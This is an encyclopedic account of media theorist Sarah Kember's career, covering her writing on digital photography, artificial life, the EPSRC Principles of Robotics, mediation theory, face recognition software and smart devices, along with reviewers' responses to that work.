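# Sarah Kember: career and work as a media theorist and publisher

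## Training, posts at Goldsmiths and first work on digital photography

Sarah Kember is a media theorist, publisher and novelist. She is Professor of New Technologies of Communication at Goldsmiths, University of London, and co-founder and Director of Goldsmiths Press. Since the early 1990s she has written, mostly as a feminist critic, about digital photography, artificial life (the attempt to create lifelike behaviour in software, machines or chemistry), smart devices and academic publishing. In her first book, *Virtual Anxiety: Photography, New Technologies and Subjectivity* (Manchester University Press, 1998), she tried to explain why new imaging technologies had caused so much unease.

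### Posts, teaching and editing

Neither the university nor the press gives Kember's degrees or says where she studied. She was publishing by 1991, when the cultural theory journal *New Formations* printed her *Medical diagnostic imaging*. By 2003 she was a senior lecturer in Goldsmiths' Department of Media and Communications, according to the author note for her book *Cyberfeminism and Artificial Life*, as reproduced by the bookseller Fishpond. She was a professor by 2015. Weinmayr's *Talk* (2015) calls her one in announcing a study day at Chelsea College of Art and Design on 8 July, as does re:publica's conference profile, *Sarah Kember*, from the same year.

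In July 2026 Goldsmiths' staff page, *Professor Sarah Kember*, still listed her as professor and Director of the press. Much of the rest of the page is older. It gives a 2012 book as her latest monograph, although its list of publications runs to 2024, so its details of her teaching may also be out of date. According to the page, she convenes the MA Digital Media and teaches its option course in critical perspectives. She also offers an unassessed online masterclass, After New Media, which draws on the 2012 book. Her former doctoral students wrote on subjects ranging from peer-to-peer file sharing to press coverage of genetically modified food. Two of them combined fields that Kember had also brought together in her own work, with one thesis on digital photography and genetics and another on artificial life and evolutionary computer games.

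Kember has co-edited two journals. David Bate and Liz Wells founded *photographies* in 2008, and Kember and Martin Lister edited early issues with them. Routledge later reprinted an editorial statement by the four in the second edition of a photography anthology. In 2015 re:publica listed Kember as co-editor of both *photographies* and *Feminist Theory*. She was no longer an editor of *photographies* by March 2024, when the journal's *About this journal* listed her on the advisory board and Bate, Wells and Julia Peck as editors. The only editorship in her Goldsmiths Press profile, *Sarah Kember*, is at *Feminist Theory*, but the profile dates from 2019 or soon after, so it is unclear whether she still held that post in late 2026.

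### Haraway and the idea of situated knowledge

Both the university and the press place Kember's work in feminist approaches to science and technology. Researchers in feminist science and technology studies examine how gender and power shape scientific knowledge and technical design, and are shaped by them. For example, they might ask whose bodies were used to define a normal result on a medical scanner.

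The American theorist Donna Haraway, who trained as a biologist, made one of the field's central arguments in the 1988 essay *Situated Knowledges*. Haraway argued that all knowledge comes from an observer with a body, instruments and a place in society, and that anyone who claims to see everything from no position is hiding the one they have. Haraway considered partial knowledge more objective because other people can question an account, and hold its author responsible for it, when the author admits where it comes from. This did not mean that all accounts were equally good. The essay's main example is vision, and Haraway mentions satellites and medical scanners among the instruments that seem to offer a view without a viewer.

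Kember wrote about pictures in terms very similar to Haraway's. In a remark that PhotoQuotations' *Sarah Kember* reproduces without a date, she described digital images as "partial rather than universal forms of knowledge" and called them "image statements" as opposed to truth. She did not mention Haraway in the remark, but she cited her directly in later work.

### Why digital images caused alarm

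The fear that Kember set out to explain had a technical basis. Light from an object alters the chemicals on a film, so a film photograph is a physical trace of something that was in front of the lens. Retouchers could always alter a print, but doing it well took skill and time. A digital image is a grid of numbers that anyone with a computer can change, and a careful editor leaves no visible sign of the change.

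William J. Mitchell, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave an example in *Intention and Artifice*. In a dispute with Libya, the Libyan ambassador called photographs of Libyan fighter aircraft fabrications. Mitchell found the charge technically plausible, since a person with some aircraft photographs, an image-capture device and cheap software could have produced such a picture in a few minutes. Jolly's *Shock Photographs, Monumental Photographs and Haptic Photographs* recounts a related worry from Fred Ritchin's *In Our Own Image*. Ritchin expected undetectable changes to weaken viewers' belief in photographs, and with it the trust between photojournalists and their public.

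The alarm puzzled Kember because the people who panicked already knew that photographs are constructions. Scholars of semiotics, the study of how signs carry meaning, had argued this for decades. Somebody chooses the moment, the frame and the caption. In her example, a photograph of the pyramids is an "image-idea" of the pyramids. If "the real is always lost in the act of representation", as she put it, digital editing cannot remove a truth that photography never had.

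Her answer was psychological. She traced the long-standing faith in photography to an "uncanny encounter with the real" that changes the viewer's experience of the self, and she called this faith persistent but irrational. On that view, teaching viewers semiotics will not remove their faith, because they did not acquire it by reasoning. The digital image threatens something viewers want from photographs, more than any guarantee that photographs ever gave. PhotoQuotations does not name the source of these remarks, but they match the subject of Kember's essay "The shadow of the object: photography and realism", which the Routledge anthology places among writings on documentary.

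Ten years after *Virtual Anxiety*, Kember (2008) discussed a famous example from Roland Barthes's *Camera Lucida* in *The Virtual Life of Photography*. Barthes, a French critic, looks for his dead mother in a photograph of her as a girl of five. He was not there when it was taken, so it cannot have captured a memory of his, yet it revives his memory of her as the adult and parent he knew. Kember concluded that photographs do not contain memories, and that memory exists somewhere between the person remembering and whatever prompts the memory. This applies to both digital and film photographs. She now called the dispute over realism a false problem, one that obscures what it claims to clarify, and noted that photography had survived digitisation despite critics' predictions.

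Peter Hamilton doubted that anyone held the belief Kember was explaining. In a hostile review for Times Higher Education of Lister's *The Photographic Image in Digital Culture*, a 1995 collection with two chapters by Kember, he wrote that only in cultural and media studies does anyone suppose that people still think the camera never lies. This misses part of Kember's case, since she assumed that viewers know better and trust photographs anyway. But it does point to a weakness in the evidence, because Mitchell and Ritchin wrote about pictures for a living and their alarm is a poor guide to what ordinary newspaper readers felt. It is also hard to test whether people trust photographs despite knowing that they can lie. Thirteen years after Ritchin's book, Jolly found its prophecy "silly and hubristic" and thought photography as distinct a medium as ever.

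### Surveillance footage and medical scans

Kember's two chapters in the 1995 collection, one on the James Bulger case and one called "Medicine's new vision?", dealt with images that people use to make practical decisions. She returned to the Bulger case in *Virtual Anxiety*.

In February 1993, two ten-year-old boys led two-year-old James Bulger out of a shopping centre in Bootle, near Liverpool, and killed him. Security cameras filmed them leaving, and the blurred pictures soon became familiar across Britain. The cameras had recorded the abduction without preventing it, and viewers already knew that he had been killed.

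Sam Hinton's review *Virtual Anxiety*, published in Screening the Past in 2000, gives the clearest description of how Kember handles such material. She connects a technology with a myth, then uses semiotics and psychoanalysis to read the myth for the hopes and fears of a society under rapid technical change. The Bulger footage suits this approach because the distress it caused had little to do with digital fakery and needs another explanation. Later research supports her choice of the case, though not her psychoanalysis. *All You Need Is Love, Love… Love Is All You Need* (2006), an article on Christianity and the murder, examines how the footage contributed to a moral panic and links wider fears about childhood to a change in the law on the age of criminal responsibility.

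Kember's interest in medical imaging went back to the 1991 article, and the subject raises the question of photographic truth in a different form. A CT scanner sends X-rays through the body from many angles and measures how much of each beam gets through. A computer then calculates a cross-section from the measurements. The result looks like a photograph of the inside of a patient, but it is made without a lens and shows a view no eye could have had. Kember's phrase "image statement" fits it well because engineers decided what the machine would measure and how the screen would display it. A scan can be accurate and still be partial in Haraway's sense, since it can be used to answer only some questions about a body.

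### Contagion, vampires and the book's reception

The fifth chapter of *Virtual Anxiety* is more about attitudes to information technology than about pictures. Kember used "contagion" for the 1980s, when scares over hackers and computer viruses made the technology look like an invader. For the 1990s she used "connectionism", meaning the newer idea of a global village. Elsewhere in the book she turned to Gothic fiction, particularly Frankenstein's monster and the vampire.

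In *Virtual Anxiety*, a short web page on the book, Miah (2007) quotes Kember's reason for using vampires. Kember argued that writers on technoscience (science and technology treated as a single enterprise) who invoke the undead want "new and illicit kinds of connection" across academic disciplines and between the organic and the inorganic. She counted her vampires as feminist figurative writing, in which an author uses an invented figure to explore ideas. The best-known example is Haraway's cyborg, which is part organism and part machine. Kember added that such figures help to "keep the monsters out of the closets" and divert people from their virtual anxieties.

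Hinton, then a research student in media studies at La Trobe University in Australia, objected in his Screening the Past review that Kember avoids the social, political and economic side of new technologies and gives little information about the technologies themselves. He advised readers who want to understand hackers to look elsewhere. He found the language dense for anyone outside cultural studies, and thought the chapters had loose and sometimes dubious links to the book's theme. He also wrote that the book added no new insights, although a few lines later he credited it with some interesting ones that were "not entirely new".

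Hinton's complaint about the missing technology has merit, because an argument about what changes when photographs become digital is easier to judge if the reader knows what a camera, a scanner or an editing program does. His complaint about politics is harder to understand, because he described Kember's stance as socialist and feminist. He seems to have wanted her to discuss institutions and money rather than metaphors, and he conceded that readers looking for a cultural approach would not mind.

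### From images to biology and computing

In *Virtual Anxiety*, Kember writes of a wish for connections between organic and inorganic realms. This is her one clear pointer to her next subject, artificial life. Other topics she had written about also suggest a link, though this is inference. "Computer virus" is a biological name for a program that copies itself. "Connectionism" is also the name of a branch of artificial intelligence whose researchers build networks of simple units loosely modelled on nerve cells. Frankenstein's monster is the standard story of manufactured life. Having written about all of these, Kember was well placed to take up artificial life in the 2003 book, but the overlap does not prove that she already had it in mind.

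Looking back in the 2008 article, Kember made the connection explicit. She wrote that two movements had brought the fields together. Engineers had made technology more biological through cybernetics, artificial intelligence and artificial life, and genetic engineers had made biology more technological. She quoted Haraway's remark that almost nothing can now be done without "literacy in biology", and argued that scholars of new media therefore also needed science and technology studies.

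She then applied the idea to photographs. Researchers in artificial life had drawn up five criteria for life: self-organisation, self-replication, evolution, autonomy and emergence, the appearance of complex order that nobody designed into the parts. Kember saw no reason why photographs could not come to meet all five. She argued that this would not make them alive, because the criteria reduce life to computation. In her view, a photograph's apparent life would only be a "mask" for its greater social and economic usefulness.

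## Artificial life, the new vitalism and rules for robots

Kember had been writing about artificial life for years before she applied those five criteria to photographs. The field, ALife for short, took shape in the late 1980s around the American computer scientist Christopher Langton, and its researchers often rely on simulated evolution. In *Soul Machine*, a catalogue essay on the artist Marina Núñez, Kember (2002) contrasted ALife researchers, who wanted "to evolve intelligent beings rather than intelligence", with those in classical artificial intelligence, who studied intelligence in the abstract.

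Tierra, a program by the ecologist Thomas Ray, is a standard example. Ray filled part of a computer's memory with short programs that could copy themselves, and he allowed errors in the copies. Programs that copied themselves more efficiently became common, and new ones appeared that Ray had not written. As Kember recounts in *Creative Evolution?*, an essay that began as a 2004 conference paper, Ray thought biologists should study all possible life, not only life on Earth. Since they could not travel to other planets to find it, he proposed making it in a computer, which required a definition of life that did not mention carbon. Kember found this circular because Ray had to define life as something that could be artificial before he could create artificial life.

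Kember had already come close to the subject of artificial life in her work on digital images in *Virtual Anxiety*. On the first page of her 2003 book, she wrote that the convergence of biology and computer science was producing a culture in which autonomy and artificiality came into question (quoted in *Loading World*, Mackie's 2009 Goldsmiths doctoral thesis). She thought her colleagues were avoiding the matter, and later called most new media studies "somewhat shy of the whole field of technoscience". She accepted that few specialists would recognise her picture of artificial life, because she set it beside genomics, evolutionary psychology and other subjects that its researchers would not count as theirs.

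### The argument of *Cyberfeminism and Artificial Life*

Kember's argument starts with biology. From the 1950s, molecular biologists worked out how the order of the units in DNA determines which proteins a cell makes, and they described the process in terms of codes and messages. The metaphor was useful, but it can also suggest the much stronger idea of life as information, that what matters about a living thing is its code and that life could therefore be copied into other materials. Langton wrote that life is "a kind of behaviour not a kind of stuff". Kember (2003), in *Cyberfeminism and Artificial Life*, criticised the idea on political grounds and traced it from biology through ALife into art, commerce and entertainment. In the later essay she added a biological objection: what a gene does depends on other genes and on the cell around it, so a gene is not a self-contained instruction.

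If genes are a program that natural selection has written, the way people act can look like part of the program's output. Kember called this "the return to Darwin". Her second chapter runs from reductionism and determinism through sociobiology (the explanation of social behaviour by natural selection) and eugenics to evolutionary psychology, in which researchers apply the same approach to the human mind. She did not dispute that species evolve. As Radhika Gajjala explains in *Sarah Kember (2003) Cyberfeminism and Artificial Life*, a review for the online journal Culture Machine, she worried about a "new biological hegemony" whose adherents "subsume rather than ignore the social". For example, a psychologist who attributed the shortage of women in engineering to the lives of prehistoric hunters would leave schools and employers out of the explanation without anyone having shown that they do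 not matter.

Kember argued that feminists should respond by taking part in the science, with what she called "a strategic investment in dialogue rather than dismissal". She thought ALife offered an opening because its researchers treat life as something a computer can calculate, yet want to build autonomous creatures whose behaviour nobody has specified. A feminist critic can take up that ambition and use it to challenge the idea that life is calculable.

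Kember placed this strategy within cyberfeminism, a strand of feminist thought and art that began in the 1990s and engages with digital technology instead of rejecting it. Her example of its early, rowdy form was the Australian art group VNS Matrix, which made a computer game about a heroine named Gen who sabotages Big Daddy Mainframe. In the book's seventh chapter, *Evolving feminism in Alife environments*, Kember (2003) called this sort of cyberfeminism "in part a kind of Calamity Jane for the new media". She wanted a more patient approach, since her readers would have to learn the science first.

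In a German review, *Wirklich wie im wirklichen Leben*, the media scholar Verena Kuni (2004) called Kember's book a toolbox for feminist work on ALife, although she noted that Kember never says what she means by cyberfeminism or whether she counts herself a cyberfeminist. Kuni was less convinced that ALife could unsettle biology. More attention to the field, she thought, might raise the standing of biological explanations and reinforce the old hierarchy of the sexes. Her doubt concerns the weakest step in Kember's argument, because a contradiction within ALife gives biologists no reason to change their minds unless they already regard ALife as biology.

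### Creatures

Kember devoted a chapter to Creatures, a 1996 computer game in which the player raises big-eyed animals called norns. The self-taught programmer Steve Grand, whose company later took the name CyberLife, designed it. The game had sold 600,000 copies by 1998, according to Times Higher Education. It makes a good test case because the norns are more than cartoons. The paper *Creatures* (Grand, Cliff and Malhotra, 1996) describes in detail how they work.

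A norn's brain contains about 1,000 simulated nerve cells. Sixteen of them each stand for one action, such as walking west or switching on whatever the norn is looking at, and the norn performs the action whose cell is most active. Each drive, such as hunger or the wish to avoid pain, is the level of a simulated chemical in the norn's body. When food lowers its hunger, the reaction also releases a reward chemical, which strengthens the connections that led the norn to eat. An experience that raises a drive releases a punishment chemical, which strengthens the connections that hold the action back. Food brings no reward when the norn isn't hungry, so norns learn to eat only when hungry. The player can also influence this learning by stroking or slapping a norn with an on-screen hand.

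The connections have a fast and a slow setting. One bad experience changes the fast setting sharply, and the norn avoids repeating the action. The fast setting then drifts back towards the slow one, which works as a running average of many experiences, so a single accident does not deter the norn permanently.

Norns also breed. Each has a single string of roughly 320 genes. When two norns mate, the program cuts the parents' strings at the boundaries between genes and joins the pieces into a new string. Occasionally it drops or duplicates a gene, and it alters a few at random. The genes specify parts, such as a chemical reaction or a region of the brain, and traits such as courage come from the way those parts interact. A mutation can therefore have effects that no programmer planned. Young norns inherit the plan of their parents' brains but not what their parents have learned. They can learn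 that only from experience, from the player or from other norns.

In their 1996 paper, Grand and colleagues declined to claim that the creatures were alive. But in a 2000 New Scientist article, quoted on Stanford University's *Creatures* page, Grand reasoned that norns reproduce and have a metabolism, "so I am happy to call them alive". Mackie describes the uproar among players when someone using the name Anti-Norn tortured norns and put them on a website. Other players argued over whether norns had rights, and some set up adoption agencies for the victims.

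According to its publisher's summary, *Cyberfeminism and Artificial Life* aims to move attention from the "nature" of possible new life to its ethics. Kember did not try to settle whether a norn is alive. She presented Creatures partly as a creation story, with section titles such as "The Creation" and "Cain's creation", and partly as a business, under the title "selling ALife". She used biblical language because, although Darwin explained living things without a creator, anyone who simulates evolution has to make the world and its first inhabitants before selection can begin.

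Mackie, who built on Kember's book, concluded that players come to find a particular definition of life natural because they use it in play. To breed a better norn, they have to think of an animal as a set of genes that any home computer can run. This is a plausible account of the game's design, but plenty of people may have bred norns for years without changing how they thought about real animals. The Anti-Norn affair gives stronger support to Kember's emphasis on ethics, because players had to decide how to treat norns while they still disagreed about what norns were.

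### Who gets to join the dialogue

Gajjala, who taught communication at Bowling Green State University in Ohio, called the book brilliant and recommended it highly. But Gajjala also asked whether the young women who make computer chips in export factories along the Mexican border, or rural women in South Africa or India, who have no access to such science, could take part in the dialogue Kember wanted. Gajjala feared that critical engagement with ALife would become an elite pursuit, because Kember relied on notions of agency and autonomy that are out of reach for much of the world's population.

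Gajjala then called the objection "an easy critique" and found some answers to it in the book itself. In the preface, Kember limits her subject to identities that develop inside the global information network, which excludes people outside it. In the second chapter, she explains how scientists came to treat some people as objects of knowledge rather than as participants, by tracing theories of evolution into the social Darwinism of nineteenth-century colonialism.

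The preface states the book's limits but does not justify them, and it does not answer Gajjala's first example. Women who make chips are part of the information network because ALife software cannot run without the hardware they produce. The historical chapter is a better answer, although it explains an exclusion without suggesting how to end it. Gajjala still saw a "troubling celebration" of ALife's radical potential, and wanted more tactics that ordinary women could use. Kember noted in *Creative Evolution?*, in a discussion of the feminist theorist and physicist Karen Barad, that information has material limits, including who has access to it, but she did not apply the point to any particular factory or village.

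### Inventive Life and the search for life on Mars

Kember, a critic of ALife, looked for an account of life that did not treat it as a code, working with the sociologists Mariam Fraser and Celia Lury. The three edited *Inventive Life: Approaches to the New Vitalism*, first as an issue of the journal Theory, Culture & Society in 2005 and then as a book from Sage in 2006. They wrote the introduction together, and Kember contributed an essay, "Metamorphoses: The Myth of Evolutionary Possibility".

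Vitalism is the view that life is a creative process that cannot be reduced to mechanism. In *On the Vitality of Vitalism*, another essay in the collection, Greco (2005) associates the term with eighteenth- and nineteenth-century biologists who held that physics and chemistry could not fully explain living things. Later scientists discussed it mostly to reject it. Supporters of the "new vitalism" extend the idea of a creative process to matter, media and technology. According to the publisher's description, Fraser, Kember and Lury's *Inventive Life* aims to consider what questions vitalism makes it possible to ask, especially about chance, relations and change. This aim is more modest than proving that a life force exists, which makes the position easier to defend but harder to test.

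Kember was interested in whether simulated evolution produces anything new. In a paper from this period, very probably "Metamorphoses", she examined two artworks. Visitors to Karl Sims's *Galápagos* (1997) chose among animated creatures on a bank of computers, and the chosen ones mated and mutated. For *Genesis* (1999), Eduardo Kac translated a biblical sentence about man's dominion over animals into Morse code and then into DNA, which he put into bacteria. Viewers could switch on an ultraviolet light that caused mutations. Kember was unimpressed by both works and called this accelerated evolution "going nowhere fast". The animated creatures resembled crabs, robots and jellyfish, and had no bodies or surroundings, while the biblical sentence changed only into nonsense.

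She developed the point in the paper on Mars, which she gave at a feminist conference at Lancaster University on 11 June 2004. The European lander Beagle 2 had vanished the previous Christmas, and two American rovers were looking for signs of past water. Kember noticed that the scientists expected to find something familiar, such as microbes like those on the early Earth. She saw the same habit in ALife, where Ray, for example, spoke of open-ended evolution yet hoped to repeat a known event, the origin of biological diversity.

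To explain what was missing, Kember turned to the French philosopher Henri Bergson, author of *Creative Evolution* in the early twentieth century. Bergson denied that evolution carries out a plan or runs like a machine, because on either view the future is already settled. He compared ordinary thinking about change to cinema, in which a projector imitates movement by showing a series of still pictures. Kember borrowed his contrast to distinguish creative evolution, in which unforeseeable forms arise over time, from a conservative kind in which existing forms return. She did not accept all of Bergson's ideas. He set living movement against inert matter, and she had criticised ALife researchers for a similar split between form and matter.

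The philosopher Elizabeth Grosz, whom Kember cites, thought evolution in ALife really was open-ended, with "direction without destination". The two disagree partly about what counts as new. Sims's creatures are new if the test is that nobody designed them. Kember set a higher standard by requiring a change in how a living thing relates to its body and surroundings. No program of the kind she described could meet that standard, however surprising the results. This makes her criticism hard to refute, but it also means she settled much of the question by choosing that standard.

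### The Principles of Robotics

Kember's 2003 book has a section on autonomous robots, and in September 2010 she joined a group that had to decide how to regulate them. Two public funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, had invited experts from technology, industry, law, the arts and social science to a retreat. Kember wrote the resulting text with thirteen others, and the EPSRC put it online in 2011. *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) is the formally published version, with only minor corrections.

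The funders had not asked for a document. Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, recalls that the academics wanted something to show for their time. The councils, for their part, feared that the British public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food. In short form, the five rules are:

1. Designers should not make robots as weapons, except for national security.
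2. Humans, not robots, are responsible agents, and they should design and operate robots to comply with existing law, including privacy law.
3. Robots are products, and manufacturers should make them safe and secure.
4. Manufacturers should not use an illusion of emotion or intent to exploit vulnerable users, and a robot's machine nature should be transparent.
5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

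The group began from Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws, under which a robot must not harm people, must obey them and must protect itself. It argued that these laws do not work in practice because a robot cannot know every way in which a person might come to harm. More importantly, the group addressed its own rules to the people who design, sell and use robots, rather than to the robots as Asimov had, because "robots are simply tools of various kinds, albeit very special tools". A robot that learns may do things its designer never foresaw, but one or more humans will still be responsible for it. To make this work, the group suggested a register like the one for cars, which would give an injured person a starting point for finding out who is responsible. Bryson adds the political reason that a company or government could escape blame if it could present a robot as responsible.

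Boden and colleagues report that the rules were incorporated into BS 8611, the British Standards Institution's guide to the ethical design of robots. BSI published the guide as *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), and Bryson points out that it lists deception and anthropomorphism as hazards. On 27 March 2023, BSI replaced that edition with *BS 8611:2023* (2023), updating parts of the guidance so that users could identify ethical risks more easily. Participants at a workshop in Sheffield reviewed the Principles in April 2016. They adopted nine of fourteen proposed changes or comments and, according to Prescott and Szollosy (2017) in *Ethical Principles of Robotics*, agreed unanimously that the text needed amending.

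Tony Prescott, who chaired the workshop, objected to the word "tools". In *Robots are not just tools*, Prescott (2017) accused the group of assuming that robots must always be what most of them are now. He argued that future machines might have real psychological capacities, perhaps including the capacity to suffer, and that people who had learned to see robots only as tools might fail to notice. He also doubted that transparency would stop people from growing attached to robots. In a 1944 experiment, viewers saw motives and feelings in moving triangles, although they could see that they were triangles. Prescott disclosed that he was a director of a company that develops companion robots.

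Bryson had answered this kind of objection at the workshop. She argued that people choose what to build, so the possibility of a robot that could suffer is a reason not to make one. Robots have owners, and it would be wrong to own a person. She also thought designers could engage people's emotions without deceiving them, as novelists do with fictional characters. Their views on attachment are closer than they seem, because Prescott's triangles also show that people can respond emotionally to things they know are not alive. Bryson's answer on suffering is strong as advice to manufacturers, but it helps less if somebody builds a robot that can suffer by accident, which is one of the dangers Prescott had in mind.

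The group's language is surprising when compared with Kember's own work. In *Creative Evolution?* she had welcomed Barad's argument that agency arises in relations between people and things and does not belong to humans alone. Michael Szollosy, a critic of the roboticists, took a similar approach in *EPSRC Principles of Robotics* (2017), which faulted the participants for starting without an adequate understanding of what it means to be human. This was an odd criticism, since the group included Kember, who had written a book on posthuman ethics. But the contrast with her work comes only from comparing the texts. Neither the Principles nor Bryson's account connects her with any particular clause, and Bryson knew of no author who was entirely happy with the result. The two positions also do not have to conflict, since Barad is concerned with how things come about and the group with who must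 answer for them. Someone could believe that a robot changes the relationships in a care home and still expect its owner to pay for the harm if it knocks a resident over.

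## Mediation, face recognition and smart devices

Barad's idea that agency arises between people and things became central to Kember's work with Joanna Zylinska, a media theorist and photographer who was then also a professor at Goldsmiths. An early result was a "live essay" in two voices, which *Creative media* (Kember and Zylinska, 2008) offered as a different way of doing critical work in the arts and humanities.

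Kember and Zylinska also supervised doctoral students together. Bales (2021) thanks both as his supervisors in *Photographic Mediation as a Mode of Production*, a Goldsmiths thesis on commercial institutions and everyday photography. Zylinska joined King's College London in 2021. She is now Professor of Media Philosophy and Critical Digital Practice there and interim director of its Centre for Attention Studies (King's College London, *Joanna Zylinska*). Kember's and Zylinska's doctoral students have both worked on mobile phones and affect, the interface in new media art, and vernacular photography, so the two probably supervised other students together besides Bales.

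### Mediation and the cut

In *Life after New Media*, Kember and Zylinska (2012) wanted to study mediation, the continuing process in which people and technologies form each other. For example, people who carry phones make looser plans because they can always call, and manufacturers then design phones for people who live that way. Kember and Zylinska regarded devices as temporary results of this process. They thought it was a mistake to start with a device, such as the smartphone, and ask what it does to its users, as scholars of new media often do.

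Kember and Zylinska described mediation as "simultaneously economic, social, cultural, psychological and technical", and also biological, rather than just a channel between a film's producer and its audience. By then, a person could take a genetic test and receive the results on a CD. They argued that life had become a medium that people could copy, alter and patent, much as they did recordings and photographs. Their cases included the Large Hadron Collider, face transplants, cosmetic surgery and smart homes. In *Life After New Media*, a review for the London School of Economics, Toffoletti found the case convincing. She agreed that "new" is a poor name for a category of gadgets when improved versions appear so quickly.

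If mediation never stops and includes everything, people have to pick out some part of it before they can say anything about it. Kember and Zylinska called this a "cut". A photographer makes one by choosing a frame and a moment, and a doctor by giving a set of symptoms a name. According to Adema's *Cutting scholarship together/apart* (2014), they considered cuts unavoidable because people need them to give the world meaning and to tell themselves apart from it. The ethical question was therefore how to "cut well", which meant allowing the thing to keep changing. They drew on Barad, who argues that people are responsible for the boundaries they help to make and for what those boundaries exclude.

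Photography was their main example, although Bergson had used snapshots to illustrate how the intellect gets change wrong. In *The Creative Power of Nonhuman Photography*, Zylinska (2015) argued that Bergson was right about time but had misunderstood photographs. In her account, we can see a process only against something that briefly holds still, such as a photograph. The photographer need not be human. For the installation *Encounters*, the artist Véronique Ducharme left automatic hunting cameras in the Quebec landscape for a year, and animals, sunrise and wind set off the shutters.

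In *Life After New Media*, a largely admiring review for Culture Machine, Ruiz (2013) wished that Kember and Zylinska had made a few more cuts in their book. He also wanted more history, since they mention the growth of plastic surgery during the First World War but do not pursue it. He asked how a method that relies on living through events could deal with media of the past.

A larger difficulty is that mediation, as they define it, excludes nothing, so it is hard to imagine a finding that would count against it. The cut is a more useful concept, because a reader can ask who drew any particular boundary and what it excludes. "Cutting well" is a looser standard. A border officer has to decide whether a traveller is the person in the passport and can't leave the matter open. Kember next turned to face recognition technology, which makes such decisions automatically.

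### How face recognition sorts faces

Smart media are everyday objects, materials and environments fitted with computing that senses, identifies or responds to people. The engineers whose work Kember read imagined homes and cities that would recognise their inhabitants and adapt to them. In *Face Recognition and the Emergence of Smart Photography*, Kember (2014) treated face recognition as photography's part in this plan. She asked how such systems learn to tell faces apart and whether "smart" was the right word for them.

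Kember described how a face recognition program finds the face in a picture and standardises the image for size, pose and lighting. The program then reduces the image to a short mathematical description, called a template, and compares the template with others in a database. The template has to be simple enough to compare quickly but detailed enough to tell people apart.

One of the two methods she examined was principal component analysis, which Matthew Turk and Alex Pentland applied to faces in 1991. The program treats each photograph as a long list of brightness values. It works out the average of all the training faces, subtracts the average from each one, and finds the patterns of light and dark that account for most of the remaining differences. These patterns, known as eigenfaces, look like blurred, ghostly faces. The program can then approximate any face as a sum:

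face ≈ average face + (w₁ × eigenface 1) + (w₂ × eigenface 2) + …

The weights w₁, w₂ and so on form the template. To recognise somebody, the program looks for a stored set of weights close to the new one.

The other method, linear discriminant analysis, starts from faces that people have already sorted into classes. The program looks for the measurements that differ most between the classes and least within them. Kember noted that engineers were using both methods to sort faces by gender. Picking one person out of a crowd was difficult, while sorting faces into groups was easier and had commercial uses, such as counting the women who entered a shop. Intel was working on a screen that would change its advertisements according to the kind of face in front of it.

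### What the software inherits

Kember traced these methods to the nineteenth-century police. In Paris, Alphonse Bertillon took eleven measurements of each criminal's body and filed them with a frontal and a profile portrait. He organised the files around a statistical average, and people came to treat distance from the average as a sign of deviance. Francis Galton, the founder of eugenics, made composite photographs to show the typical face of a group, and Havelock Ellis wrote that beautiful faces were rare among criminals. In the 1970s police forces used PhotoFIT, a kit of printed features from which a witness could assemble a suspect's face. Its inventor, Jacques Penry, believed that a fleshy mouth suggested poor control of the emotions. Kember, who had discussed PhotoFIT in *Virtual Anxiety*, argued that Penry took his standard proportions, which he presented as universal, from a young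 white man.

She found the same practices in modern software. The systems she examined needed an evenly lit picture taken from the front or the side, in effect a police mug shot. One group of researchers made more errors when classifying women and attributed this to a lack of "prominent and distinct facial features". Programs that recognised emotions sorted them into six types, and designers had trained most of these programs on people who were posing. Kember also thought the public wanted more from the technology than it could deliver. After James Bulger's murder, and again after the attacks of 11 September 2001, people were angry that cameras had filmed the culprits without stopping them.

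The historical comparison is stronger in some places than in others. The average face in principal component analysis resembles a Galton composite, but eigenfaces describe how people differ from the average, differences that Galton's method blurred away. Kember likened linear discriminant analysis to Ellis's criminal types. The likeness holds when the classes are men and women, but when engineers use the method to identify people, each class normally consists of several pictures of one person rather than a social type.

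Her proposal for changing the software has a similar weakness. In 2002 Koray Balci and Volkan Atalay trained a small neural network to estimate gender from eigenface weights. They then "pruned" it by repeatedly deleting connections and retraining it, and accuracy fell by only a few percentage points. In *Gender Estimation in Face Recognition Technology* (2013), an earlier and shorter version of the argument, Kember interpreted pruning as a way of strengthening categories by deleting the links between them. She rewrote the instructions as a "connecting algorithm" that would add links and treat faces as "female-male-black-white-old-young". But the connections in a neural network are numerical links between its units, and restoring them would not make its categories any less rigid. The rewritten code works better as a figure of speech, like Haraway's cyborg, to which Kember herself compared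 the resulting faces. She also accepted that people cannot avoid classifying, and that the important questions are who does it, how and why.

Much of the technical detail is out of date as of 2026. Engineers have largely replaced both methods with deep neural networks, which learn to tell people apart from very large photograph collections. These systems handle turned heads, glasses and poor light far better, so most of the failures Kember listed now offer little protection from being recognised. Facebook, her example of a site that turned face recognition on by default, stopped using it to suggest tags in 2021.

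Her account of the categories has lasted better. A program that estimates gender or age still needs categories chosen by people and, usually, training pictures labelled by people. Errors also remained uneven after the method changed. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that many systems produced more false matches for women than for men, although the gaps varied widely between products. Cameras can still identify people at a distance without their consent, and better accuracy makes this more worrying. But engineers can train a system to identify individuals without gender or race labels, so Kember's claim that these systems recognise faces by sorting them into types now applies mainly to products designed to sort people.

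### *iMedia* and the smart home

Kember extended the criticism from software to the theories other scholars used to discuss it. Palgrave published her book *iMedia: The Gendering of Objects, Environments and Smart Materials*, which is about 120 pages long, in 2016. In a public conversation about the new Goldsmiths Press, she told the artist Eva Weinmayr that she had agreed to a short book because she could write it differently.

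Her main target was object-oriented ontology, a philosophical school that holds that objects exist independently of human knowledge and of their relations. She singled out two of its best-known writers, Graham Harman and Ian Bogost. Bogost defends a "flat ontology", in which a person, a lighthouse and a chipmunk all exist equally.

Kember first asked what is missing when a theorist describes a smart object by itself. Such a description leaves out the people who built the object, the people meant to use it and the theorist writing about it, along with the differences of gender and power between them. Her question "who writes?" is close to Haraway's objection to a view from nowhere.

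Kember then argued that this way of writing suits the companies that sell smart devices, which want customers to notice a convenient surface and forget the computing and data collection behind it. Her main example was glass, which people look through without thinking about it, even when it contains a display. She linked it to Cinderella, whose slipper connects glass with housework and magical transformation. In a passage that Younes Saramifar quotes in the LSE Review of Books, she wrote that the new attention to objects "serves to align markets and metaphysics".

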